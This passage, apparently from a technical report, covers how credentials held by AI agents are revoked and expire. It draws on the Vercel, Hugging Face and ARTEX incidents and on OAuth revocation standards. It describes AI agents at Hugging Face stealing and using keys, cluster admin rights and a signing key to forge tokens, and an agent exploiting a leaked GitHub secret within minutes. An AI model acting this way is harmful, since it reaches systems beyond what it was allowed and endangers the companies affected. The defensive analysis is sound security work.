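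The published dates don't establish how long the stolen token worked. Context.ai says that it found and stopped the break-in in March 2026, and that the intruder took the tokens before the company shut the environment down. Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April, but its bulletin gives no date for the first access or for the revocation of the employee's token.

Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, implying 22 months of access, but later corrected it to February 2026, implying about two months. The June 2024 date also fits badly with Context.ai's account, because the office suite did not exist until a year later. The February date refers to a reported malware infection on a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro lists that infection as confirmed, while *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, by the security vendor Wiz, calls it unconfirmed. The March date is firmer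 because it comes from the company that was broken into.

In March, Context.ai closed the cloud environment, ended the product, hired investigators and warned one customer it had identified as affected. It did not learn until April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Closing the environment stopped Context.ai from using the tokens there, but a stolen copy could keep working until it expired or someone revoked the permission at Google. In April, Vercel published the Context.ai application's identifier so that other companies could look for it in their own accounts. Wiz advised administrators to check whether each user's token was still active and to revoke it if so.

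Context.ai had therefore detected the break-in but not the theft that mattered most to Vercel. The theft of the Vercel employee's token went undetected for weeks after the intrusion had ended. After a break-in at a system that holds tokens, it is safer to revoke all of them at once than to wait for proof that the intruder copied any particular one.

Revoking the employee's grant would have blocked only the first step of the breach. Vercel told affected customers to replace their exposed secrets and warned that deleting a project or account would not be enough, because the secrets might still give access to other systems. *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026), by the software company Trunk, reports that Trunk replaced every key, token and credential it had stored as a variable at Vercel, whether or not it had marked them as sensitive. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months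 after disclosing it.

One of the exposed keys may have leaked before Vercel told customers about the breach. Trend Micro cites a Vercel customer whom OpenAI alerted to a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is a single public post, and Trend Micro cautions that it doesn't prove Vercel knew of the breach by then.

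Narrow scoping would probably have made more difference here than in the Drift case. An agent that builds presentations needs the files for the presentation and perhaps a folder to save them in. If the agent had used its own Google account with only those files shared, the thief would have had a few documents and no employee account to take over. A partial restriction might have helped much less, because nobody has disclosed how the intruder got from the Workspace account into Vercel's internal systems, and even a token limited to email might have been enough to get in.

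Separate keys would have helped Vercel's customers only if the customers had also stored them separately or marked them as sensitive. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly contains 10 to 30 variables, though not all of them are secrets.

### Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was unusual because a group of AI agents stole the credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through the credentials one by one, using the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Delinea sells software for controlling access to credentials, so it has an interest in presenting the breach as a credential problem, but the details below come from that timeline.

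The agents first got Amazon cloud keys and a database password from the environment settings of a data-processing program. The password had no expiry date and gave them read access to an internal database. They later obtained tokens valid for 24 hours, and on the evening of 11 July they read a single stored object containing 136 keys.

Three of the secrets they collected had an especially wide reach:

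- A key to the company's private network let the agents register their own devices on it, which they did 181 times.
- A connector credential, which an internal service used to reach Hugging Face's clusters (groups of computers that run its programs), gave them full administrator rights on two clusters within one second, and they went on to reach most of the others.
- A signing key let them create identity tokens that Hugging Face's systems would accept as genuine.

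The agents did much less damage than these credentials allowed. They read the internal database but did not change it, and no change they made to internal code reached a released product. The only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to benchmark tests. They tried destructive commands on the cloud systems only in a test mode that doesn't carry them out. A thief who wanted to delete data or hold it for ransom could have done far more with the same credentials.

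The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 41 hours after the agents had read the 136 keys. The 24-hour limit on the tokens was too long to interrupt the agents, because they read their first cluster token at 10:10 on 11 July and had administrator rights on two clusters by 22:43, about twelve and a half hours later.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had carried out the attack, but it could revoke the credentials without knowing.

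OpenAI, which was investigating separately, asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The agents also held the signing key, so revoking tokens one at a time would not have been enough. Anyone with that key can make a new token as soon as the old one stops working, and nothing in the new token shows that it is forged. The remedy is to replace the key and have every system reject tokens signed with the old one, which also cuts off legitimate programs until they get new tokens. Hugging Face replaced the key. Investigators had seen the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets.

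The connector credential is the closest match in these cases to the example company's shared key. Hugging Face used one credential for many clusters and gave it administrator rights on all of them. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." If each cluster had had its own connector credential, a thief who stole one could have reached only that cluster, and the logs would have shown which connector's credential was in use.

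Hugging Face would have lost that benefit if it had stored all the separate credentials in the object that held the 136 keys. Delinea advises keeping the signing key in a separate service that signs tokens on request, so that ordinary programs never hold it. An intruder could still ask that service for tokens, but only while they had access to it.

### How quickly thieves use leaked keys

In all three cases, the intruders had days or weeks before anyone revoked the credentials. Recent reports suggest that seconds or minutes can be enough.

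Decoy servers have recorded some of the fastest uses of stolen credentials. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports results from a security researcher's decoys, which held fake Amazon credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries them. Over six days, thieves using six rented machines on Google's cloud stole 53 of these credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the credential to run the cheapest model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. The thieves had automated the whole sequence, so no engineer could have revoked a real key in time to prevent its first use. This was a single operation looking for this kind of credential, and keys that leak elsewhere may go unnoticed for longer.

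In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent running on ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, searched public code on GitHub and found a leaked login secret for an application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, and that the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds. The article also cites an FBI alert that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

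The leak-detection company GitGuardian paid for that article, and one of its employees wrote it. The five-minute figure comes from Microsoft, however, and is counted from when the agent began its search. The secret may have been public long before then, so the figure doesn't measure how long a newly leaked key stays unused.

Thieves can profit from a stolen key without stealing any data. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the model's work. The security vendor Bitsight, which found the tool, could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 scanned computers. A thief who uses the budget setting to keep each key's spending low can stay under the spending caps described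 earlier and may avoid attention for longer.

How long leaked keys stay valid is harder to measure than how quickly thieves try them. A researcher who finds a key in public can't tell whether it works without using it, and using it may mean entering someone else's account. Apiiro's figures for Claude Code settings files measure only how long the secrets had been exposed. The breaches give a few firmer minimums. Drift's Salesforce tokens still worked ten days after their first known misuse, and the agents at Hugging Face logged in with a password that had no expiry date.

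### Attacks on gateways

Gateways that hold many agents' keys are an obvious target for the same thieves, and attackers are already looking for them. On 28 December 2025, two machines began testing servers for access to more than 73 AI models, according to figures from the security company GreyNoise in *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*. In eleven days they opened 80,469 sessions, about five a minute, looking for badly configured gateways that would pass requests on to commercial models.

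Wiz saw more direct attacks when it ran decoy AI systems for 90 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes sustained attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, including attempts to extract credentials from running systems. Both counts come from companies that sell security products. The counts show that attackers are attempting these attacks, but because decoys have no real customers, they don't show how often such attacks succeed against gateways in ordinary use.

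The two kinds of attack call for different defences. An attacker who extracts keys from a gateway can use them anywhere until someone revokes each key at the service that issued it. If a gateway accepts requests from strangers, the operator has to make it check who is calling. Replacing the keys would not stop an attacker there, because the gateway would start using the new ones and the attacker never needs to see them.

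## How revocation works and how long it takes

At 9:20 an engineer at the example company learns that someone has copied the support agent's token, and revokes it. The thief's next call might fail a second later, or the token might keep working until 10:00. The revocation delay is the time from the engineer's command to the last request a tool server accepts with that token.

The revocation command goes first to the issuer, which records that the token is no longer valid. If the issuer runs many servers, the record has to spread to all of them. The tool server receiving the thief's calls then has to get this information too, either by querying the issuer or by receiving a copy. South recommends that operators be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly. How promptly they can do so depends mostly on how long the record takes to reach the issuer's other servers and the tool server.

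A tool server that works without contacting the issuer can't have current information about revocations. If it last contacted the issuer at 9:19, it has no information about a revocation at 9:20. For this reason, the developers of Legant, a small open-source project for authorizing agents, dismiss this market's common promise of "instant offline revocation" as physically impossible.

### What a revocation request does

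*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way for software to revoke an OAuth token. The agent's client software sends the token to the issuer's revocation address, with credentials that identify the client. The issuer checks those credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that client, and invalidates the token.

Under the standard, invalidation takes place immediately. The standard includes a caveat that, in practice, some of the issuer's servers may have the update before others do. It recommends that implementers keep that window short, but sets no maximum.

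The issuer returns the success code 200 both when it revokes a valid token and when the client sends an invalid one. This makes sense for ordinary use, because the client has nothing more to do if the token is already invalid. In an emergency, however, an engineer who pastes in a token with its last few characters missing may get a success code while the stolen token still works. Code 503 means that the issuer can't handle the request for now, and the client must then assume that the token still exists.

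Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard for events such as a user logging out or uninstalling an application, and they write that it isn't generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens. A revocation request has to include the token itself, so a security team that knows only that one of the support agent's tokens has leaked may be unable to make the request. The team would then need the issuer's own administration tools, which can usually find tokens by agent or by user.

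### Why an access token can outlive its refresh token

Issuers that follow the standard must let clients revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. This difference matters for the billing agent, which received two tokens at 9:00: an access token valid until 10:00 and a refresh token for getting the next one.

Suppose a thief copies both tokens and the engineer revokes the refresh token at 9:20. Neither the agent nor the thief can now get a new access token. But the access token from 9:00 is a separate credential, and if the invoice system accepts it without checking with the issuer, it works for another 40 minutes. At five calls a second, the thief can make 12,000 calls in that time.

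When a client revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those that came from the same grant of permission. This helps only at tool servers that learn the tokens are no longer valid. When a client revokes an access token, the standard allows the issuer to revoke the matching refresh token but doesn't require it. If an engineer revokes only the access token, a thief who has the refresh token may be able to get a new access token within seconds. It is safer to revoke the refresh token first and then deal with any access tokens still in use. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds when they cut off Drift.

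Auth0's *Revoke Access to APIs Using Application Grants* describes a similar case that involves no theft. A company gives a business partner an access token that lasts a month, and then the contract ends. Deleting the partner's grant stops the partner from getting another token, but the current one works until it expires. Auth0's access tokens last 24 hours by default, so at that setting a partner or a thief could keep access for up to a day after the deletion.

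### Asking the issuer about every call

The tool server can avoid this most directly by checking each token with the issuer before acting on a call. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the exchange. When the billing agent calls the invoice system, the invoice system sends the token to the issuer and gets back a reply in which the field `active` is true or false. If it is true, the reply can also list the token's scope, its expiry time and the client that requested it. Before replying, the issuer must check everything that applies to the token, including whether it has expired, whether someone has revoked it and whether it is valid at that tool server. If the token is inactive, the reply should not give the reason.

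With this design, the tool server refuses the first call that arrives after the issuer has recorded the revocation. A delay is still possible if the issuer keeps several copies of its records and the lookup reaches an old one. Work that the tool server accepted before the revocation can also continue.

Checking each token with the issuer adds a network request to every call. An agent that makes five calls a second causes 18,000 lookups an hour. Each call also takes longer because the tool server waits for the reply. The tool server needs its own credential to make these requests, since otherwise strangers could use the issuer to test guessed tokens.

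Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, think the extra time is usually acceptable. In their proposed system, a user gives a travel-planning agent permission to arrange a holiday, and that agent passes parts of its permission to others that book flights, hotels and restaurant tables. If the user revokes the first agent's permission, the booking services detect this when they check the chain of grants, and refuse all the agents below it. The user can therefore stop all of them in an emergency without revoking each agent's permission separately. However, a service that checks every link needs more information per call as the chain gets longer. The scheme is so far only a proposal.

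A tool server that checks with the issuer on every call also needs a rule for when the issuer is down. In Legant's version of this design, the tool server treats a lookup error as an inactive token and refuses the call. No revoked token gets through, but a ten-minute outage at the issuer stops every agent for ten minutes.

### Reusing the answer for a while

A tool server can make fewer lookups by caching (storing and reusing) the issuer's replies. If the invoice system keeps each reply for 60 seconds, the billing agent causes one lookup a minute instead of 300.

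A thief making five calls a second can also make roughly 300 calls with the revoked token. If the invoice system checks the token one second before the engineer revokes it, it accepts the token for another 59 seconds, which is enough time for 295 calls. At r calls per second and a cache time of c seconds, the tool server makes one lookup for every r × c calls and accepts up to r × c calls after a revocation. Halving the cache time halves the number of calls a thief can make but doubles the lookups. A thief may also call faster than the agent usually does, and so make many more calls in the same 60 seconds.

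Richer lets the operator choose the cache time, but if the reply contains the token's expiry time, the tool server must not use the reply past that time. For very sensitive systems, Richer suggests turning caching off. Each tool server has its own cache, so an agent that uses five tools loses access to them at five different moments, and the revocation is complete only when it has lost access to the last one.

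Caching makes short outages less disruptive. If the issuer goes down for 30 seconds, the invoice system can keep accepting tokens it has recently checked. It also keeps accepting a token that someone revoked just before the outage, until the cached reply expires.

### Signed tokens that a tool server checks alone

Many issuers avoid lookups altogether by putting the necessary information in the token. The token contains the agent's identity, scope, audience and expiry time, and the issuer signs it. The tool server checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it downloaded earlier, then reads the expiry time and decides. It sends no request to the issuer, so the check is quick and still works during an outage. (Agents can't renew their tokens while the issuer is down, so a long outage stops them as their tokens run out.)

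Revoking such a token changes a record that the tool server never checks. The signature stays valid, so the token works until its TTL ends, however fast the engineer reacts. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation under these conditions extremely hard or even impossible.

The issuer's only remedy is to replace the signing key, a blunt measure that Hugging Face took in July 2026. Otherwise, the operator can choose a shorter TTL in advance or add one of the two mechanisms below to notify the tool servers of revocations.

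### Lists of revoked tokens

Tool servers can периодically download a list of revoked tokens and check each incoming token against their own copy. Legant's list contains the identifiers of all revoked tokens that have not yet expired. In its documented example, a tool server fetches the list every 10 seconds, and the issuer's web server may serve a copy up to 5 seconds old. A revocation that just misses one fetch therefore takes effect within about 15 seconds.

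The list stays short because expired tokens drop off it. If the company revokes ten tokens an hour and none lasts longer than an hour, the list never holds more than about ten entries. The issuer signs the list to prevent tampering in transit and numbers each version so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) is a larger effort that is close to becoming an internet standard. As of November 2026, it was with the editors who prepare such standards for publication. The issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits when it creates the token. In the simplest version, 0 means valid and 1 means invalid. A row for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression, and less afterwards if most tokens have the same status. The tool server downloads the whole row and looks up the position written in the token. The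 draft also defines a "suspended" status, which would suit a token that someone only suspects has leaked.

The list's signed wrapper can include an expiry time and a suggested time between downloads. Looker and colleagues don't prescribe one value for all uses, so adopting the standard doesn't by itself determine how long revocation takes. A calendar service might fetch the list once an hour and a payment service every few seconds.

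Websites have faced the same choice for years with the certificates that prove their identity. Looker and colleagues recall that lists of revoked certificates scaled badly, while asking the issuer about one certificate at a time revealed which site a person was visiting. A later method had the website pass on the issuer's answer, but the information was older. The privacy problem is small for a company's own agents, since the company may want a record of where its tokens are used. It matters more for an agent that acts for a private customer across many firms' systems.

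If the tool server can't reach the list's address, it still has its last copy. By default, Legant keeps accepting tokens that are not on this outdated copy, so in the worst case a revoked token works until its TTL ends. An operator can instead have the tool server refuse all tokens once the list is, say, 30 seconds out of date.

### Pushed security events

With a list, some of the delay comes from waiting for the next download. The issuer could instead message each tool server as soon as someone revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending signed security messages between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those messages contain. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025.

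*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers events concerning "human or robotic users", so it includes agents. Two event types are most relevant to revocation. "Session revoked" identifies a session, which the receiver can then end. "Credential change" reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential.

The listed credential types include passwords, PINs, certificates and physical security keys, but not API keys or OAuth tokens. The sender and receiver may agree on other types, so a company that wants to announce this way that its support agent's API key is revoked would first have to agree on the wording with each tool provider.

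The receiver may have to fetch these events, although they are commonly described as being sent to it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft on making different companies' systems work together, allows two delivery methods. The sender can push each event to the receiver, or the receiver can poll, meaning that it asks at intervals whether there is anything new. A receiver needs to support only one method, and the default is polling if it names neither when it sets up the connection. An operator may therefore be using polling without realising it, with the same delay as a fetched list. The draft sets no deadline for delivery by either method.

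Lost messages are the main weakness. A tool server that has received nothing for an hour can't tell whether there were no revocations or the connection was broken. The profile partly deals with this by requiring senders to produce a test event when a receiver asks for one. A receiver that asks every five minutes can discover a broken connection within about five minutes. If the connection stays broken, a revoked signed token works until it expires, and a revoked API key with no expiry date could work indefinitely at a tool server that relies only on events.

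An event can include both the time of the revocation and the time when the sender created the message. In one of the specification's examples, which uses illustrative values, the two times are 168 seconds apart. An operator can compare the same fields in real messages to see how much of the delay occurred before the message was created.

Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list Google, Okta, Cisco and IBM among the framework's adopters. This is some evidence that makers of identity software widely support it, but a company can adopt it for employees' logins without using it for agents' tokens.

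### Comparing the designs

| How the tool server checks a token | Longest normal delay | Cost per call | When the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | Until all the issuer's own records agree | One request to the issuer | Refuses every call, or accepts tokens unchecked |
| Asks, then reuses the reply | The cache time, plus the issuer's own delay | One request per token in each cache period | Accepts recently checked tokens, then as above |
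| Checks the signature and expiry time | The rest of the token's TTL | No request | Accepts tokens until they expire |
| Also checks a downloaded list | The time between downloads, plus the age of the copy served | No request, but regular downloads | Uses the old list, then refuses tokens or relies on the TTL |
| Also acts on security events | No fixed limit before the TTL ends | No request, but a connection to maintain | Gets no events and relies on the TTL |

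A company can use different designs for different requests. The invoice system could check with the issuer before every refund, since refunds are costly and fairly rare, and accept signed tokens for invoice lookups without asking the issuer. Only requests where a minute's delay in revocation could be expensive would then need the extra check.

The last column needs the same kind of decision. A reporting tool can reasonably keep working through an outage, while a payment tool probably should not. Attackers may also cause the outage. If tool servers accept old information when they can't reach the issuer, a thief who can block that connection can also block the revocation. If they refuse every request, an attacker who can overload the issuer can stop all the company's agents without stealing anything. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that attackers might flood the revocation address, which would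 keep the engineer's command from getting through.

### Revoking all of a user's tokens at once

The 2013 standard lets a client revoke the tokens it holds, one at a time. After a break-in, a security team would rather cut off everything with one command. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside system, such as a company's login service or incident-response software, to ask an issuer to revoke all of one user's tokens. The request identifies the user, for example by email address, and doesn't need to include any tokens.

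On receiving it, the issuer must revoke all of the user's active refresh tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new tokens. It should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because it may be impossible with signed tokens that tool servers check without contacting the issuer. An issuer can therefore follow the proposal fully and still leave a thief with a working access token, as in the billing agent's case.

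The success reply, code 204, means that revocation has begun, but some tokens may still work. If incident-response software shows a green tick on receiving a 204, the tick means only that the request was accepted. Parecki's latest version adds an optional second message, a CAEP "session revoked" event, which the issuer can send when it has revoked everything.

The proposal fits people better than agents. If the support agent has a separate token for each customer it is helping, stopping it would take one request per customer. Each request would also log that customer out of every other application that uses the same issuer. An agent with its own entry in the issuer's user directory would be easier to stop, but a person or program would then have to log it in again.

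A credential that can log out any user is also dangerous if stolen. Parecki advises giving each caller its own narrow credential for revocation requests, and the same advice applies to the agents.

The proposal has no official standing. It was an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards. It expired in August 2026. A company that wants a single command of this kind has to rely on what its issuer offers.

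### Deleted Google API keys

Standards documents set rules for revocation but don't include measurements of how quickly providers carry it out. In May 2026, the security company Aikido published measurements for Google in Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Leon ran ten trials over two days, each time creating an API key, deleting it, and then sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

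Across the trials, the deleted key kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23. Google's console stops listing a key as soon as the user deletes it, and doesn't warn that the key may still work. The deletion dialog reads, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests."

The deleted key's success rate fell unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Some of Google's servers rejected the key within seconds while others kept accepting it, so whether a request succeeded depended on which server it reached. Even a 5% success rate would not slow a thief much, because a script sending five requests a second would get one through about every four seconds.

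The share of requests that succeeded after a key was deleted also varied by location. In five more trials, Leon deleted one key and sent requests from three of Google's data centre regions at once. In the first trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded during the first minute, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% from the American and European machines and 22% from the Asian one. Leon could not explain the difference from outside Google, and notes that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily reach servers there. An engineer who deletes a key and sees requests fail from one office therefore can't conclude that they fail everywhere.

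The delay depends on the type of credential, not just on the size of Google's systems. Leon found that newer Gemini API keys, which start with "AQ.", stopped working about one minute after deletion, and service account keys after about five seconds. The older keys had the same long delay whether they gave access to Gemini, to the BigQuery database service or to Maps. A company can therefore shorten the delay by choosing another type of credential where the service allows it.

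The five-second figure may not apply to access tokens that a thief obtained before the deletion. A program normally uses a service account key to obtain these short-lived tokens, and Leon gives no separate figure for them. They might last longer, for the same reason that an access token can outlive its refresh token.

Ten trials are enough to show that the delay is long and irregular, but not to find its upper limit. Leon kept the request rate low out of consideration for Google, and could not say whether an attacker sending requests faster would have found servers that accepted the key for longer. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect, which is somewhat longer than the delay in the longest trial.

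During that half hour, a security team can watch a graph in Google's console that shows traffic by credential. Requests that succeed with the deleted key still appear under that key, so the team can see whether the thief is getting through. Rejected requests are harder to interpret because Google groups them under `apikey:UNKNOWN` with rejected requests from any other deleted key. They might come from the thief or from a forgotten program that still has an old key.

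While the support agent's deleted key still works, a thief could use it to send new requests. If the project has Gemini turned on, the thief could also download files the company has uploaded and read cached conversations. A thief who notices the deletion might hurry to copy this data.

The delay also weakens one defense against key theft, which is to create a new key for each task and delete it when the task ends. A company doing this with the older Google keys would have to assume that each key keeps working for about 23 minutes after it is deleted, even if the task took only two minutes.

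Aikido reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". Leon understands the reply to mean that Google regards slow propagation as a known property of the system, not a security flaw. This view has some merit, because large services often let updates spread gradually so that they can stay fast and keep running when some machines fail. Users rarely notice if a changed profile picture takes a minute to appear everywhere. But a user may delete a key to stop someone who is using it at that moment, and nothing in the deletion dialog indicates that they need to wait.

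Leon repeated some checks a few weeks after the main trials and saw the same behaviour. The measurements describe Google's systems up to May 2026. Google could shorten the delay without announcing it, so a company that depends on these keys should time a deletion itself.

### AWS and the few seconds after a revocation

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is much faster. According to Leon, the researcher Eduard Agavriloae found that a deleted AWS access key keeps working for about four seconds. In that time, an agent that reads five invoices a second would read about 20 more.

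The delay is more serious if the stolen key can change permissions, because its holder may be able to use those seconds to restore their own access. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes tests against an automated tool that had full administrator rights in an AWS account. The testers tried about a dozen ways of cutting the tool off, including the ones AWS recommends. Nearly all failed because the tool could undo them faster than a person could apply them. AWS has since stopped deactivated keys from creating new access keys, but other gaps remained when Sonrai Security tested.

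Denying access at the level of the organisation, above the account that the intruder controlled, worked reliably. AWS calls this a service control policy. Even an intruder with full rights in a member account can't remove it. A company can prepare such a policy in advance and name the stolen identity in it when needed.

The method is available only to customers who group their accounts under AWS Organizations, and it doesn't apply to identities in the management account at the top of the group. Sonrai Security sells a product that relies on these policies, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

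Few agents need to change permissions. If an agent's key can only read one folder and write to another, nobody can use it to restore the agent's access after revocation. Narrow scope therefore makes revocation more dependable, as well as limiting what a thief can reach before the key is revoked.

### Microsoft and other providers

A blog post from February 2026, *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, reports short tests at several companies. At Microsoft, the blogger disabled a user account in Entra, the company's identity service, and the account could still make requests for about 9 seconds. In another run, the change took about 14 seconds to appear. The post also cites Microsoft documentation that tells customers to expect delays of up to 15 minutes. An operator planning for an emergency should use the 15-minute figure, because two short runs are weak evidence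 of how long the delay could be in an emergency.

At Google, disabling a service account took effect in about five seconds, which agrees with Leon's figure for deleted service account keys. At Alibaba Cloud, a test account could still list its own policies six seconds after the blogger denied it every action.

| Provider and action | Measured delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google: delete an older API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Ten trials |
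| Google: delete a newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Shorter check |
| Google: delete a service account key | About 5 seconds | Shorter check |
| Google: disable a service account | About 5 seconds | One blogger, repeated runs |
| AWS: delete an access key | About 4 seconds | One researcher's finding |
| Microsoft Entra: disable a user account | About 9 and 14 seconds | One blogger, two runs |
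| Alibaba Cloud: deny an account all actions | At least 6 seconds | One blogger, one run |

These tests measured different actions, so the table isn't a ranking of providers. Disabling an account, deleting a key and denying an action may update different records, and Google's results alone range from 5 seconds to 23 minutes. For the same reason, the figures can't be applied to keys from GitHub, OpenAI or Anthropic. A company whose agents use those services needs a revocation time for the exact type of credential it has issued, measured from the places where its agents and tools run.

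## How expiry ends access and what short lifetimes cost

The token issued to the billing agent at 9:00 stops working at 10:00, even if nobody at the company knows that a thief has a copy. The issuer wrote that end time into the token, and the tool server compares it with its own clock on every call. Shortly before 10:00, the agent requests a new token from the issuer, and if the issuer grants it, the agent keeps working without interruption.

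Revocation can only begin once someone suspects a theft, and the theft of the Vercel employee's token went unnoticed for weeks. A one-hour token would have stopped working within the hour, unless the thief could renew it.

Renewal also gives the issuer a regular chance to refuse access. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes as one way to make agents' access revocable. Once an agent's permission is revoked, the issuer refuses the next renewal, and the last token expires within about five minutes. The tool servers never have to check for revocations. AWS applies the same principle. According to its *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, users can get new temporary credentials only while they still have permission to request them.

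### Clock differences

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines a widely used format for signed tokens. A tool server must reject such a token from the time given in its `exp` field. The field is optional, and a token without it never expires. Because computers' clocks differ slightly, the standard lets the tool server accept tokens shortly after they expire, "usually no more than a few minutes".

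Some libraries accept tokens for a short time after they expire, which can double the life of a five-minute token. Nefedov's *Dotnet authentication clock skew* quotes Microsoft code that allows 300 extra seconds by default, and Microsoft's *IdentityConfigurationElement.MaximumClockSkew Property* gives the same default for an older library. Another library, whose documentation the database company Materialize hosts, allows 60 seconds.

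Too little leeway for clock differences causes valid tokens to be rejected. In GitLab's *Add more leeway for JWT expiration time*, a developer describes new tokens that had expired on arrival because two programs' clocks were more than five seconds apart. An operator who wants very short lifetimes should synchronise the clocks before reducing the leeway.

### What the thief can renew

Suppose a thief finds the billing agent's access token in a tool server's log at 9:20. The refresh token isn't there, because the agent sends it only to the issuer, so the thief has 40 minutes until the access token expires. Flanagan (2024) points out in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* that a thief who wants to continue must keep intercepting new tokens, which makes discovery more likely. But expiry doesn't close the leak, so a thief who can read the log all day will find another working token there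 after each renewal.

A thief who also has the refresh token can obtain new access tokens directly. Cutting the access token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes hardly affects this thief, who only has to renew more often. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) warned in its January 2025 security guidance that refresh tokens attract attackers because they represent all the access granted to a client.

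Some programs need their own secret as well as the refresh token to log in to the issuer and renew. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is usually a public client in OAuth terms, meaning a program that can't keep such a secret safe. Other agents, like the one in WSO2's tutorial, log in with an ID and a secret instead, and whoever steals that secret can keep renewing until someone replaces it.

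A thief who controls the machine where the agent runs can renew credentials just as the agent does. With workload identity federation there may be no stored key to copy, but the thief can ask the cloud platform for a signed identity token and exchange it for an access token. No TTL is short enough to stop this while the thief remains on the machine. Expiry helps once the company removes the thief, because any access tokens the thief copied then run out. If the thief also took a refresh token or a secret, the company still has to revoke it.

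### Refresh-token rotation

Rotation makes each refresh token work only once. At 10:00 the billing agent sends refresh token R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The issuer invalidates R1 but keeps a record that R2 replaced it.

Suppose a thief copied the refresh token R1 at 9:30 and tries it at 10:05. R1 has already been used, and the issuer can't determine whether the agent or a thief sent it this time, so it revokes R2. The thief gets no access, but the agent loses its access and needs a new grant, which may require a person to log in.

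A thief who uses R1 before the agent does gets more access. If the thief uses it at 9:35, the issuer gives the thief R2, and nothing looks wrong until the agent sends R1 at 10:00. The issuer then revokes R2, but the thief's access token from 9:35 may work until 10:35 at a tool server that doesn't check with the issuer. With a shorter TTL, the agent renews sooner and exposes the theft earlier, and the thief's last access token also expires sooner.

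Reuse detection depends on the real agent continuing to renew its access. If the company retired the agent without cancelling its grant, a thief can keep renewing undetected, because nobody else will present an old token. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but a thief who renews every hour keeps the grant active.

Rotation can also raise false alarms. If the issuer's reply gets lost, the agent may send R1 again, which looks like theft. Two running copies of one agent cause the same problem if they share a refresh token, so each copy needs its own.

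The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires issuers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, but it only recommends short-lived access tokens and sets no maximum lifetime. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a protocol that recommends short lifetimes but makes enforcement optional. For example, a thief with a token that lasts for hours could repeat an agent's hotel reservation many times.

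### Tokens bound to a key

An issuer can also bind a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one method:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and keeps the private key to itself.
2. When it requests an access token, it sends a statement signed with the private key. The issuer ties the token to the matching public key.
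3. For each call, the agent signs a new statement containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest (short fingerprint) of the token.
4. The tool server accepts the call only if the signature matches the key tied to the token.

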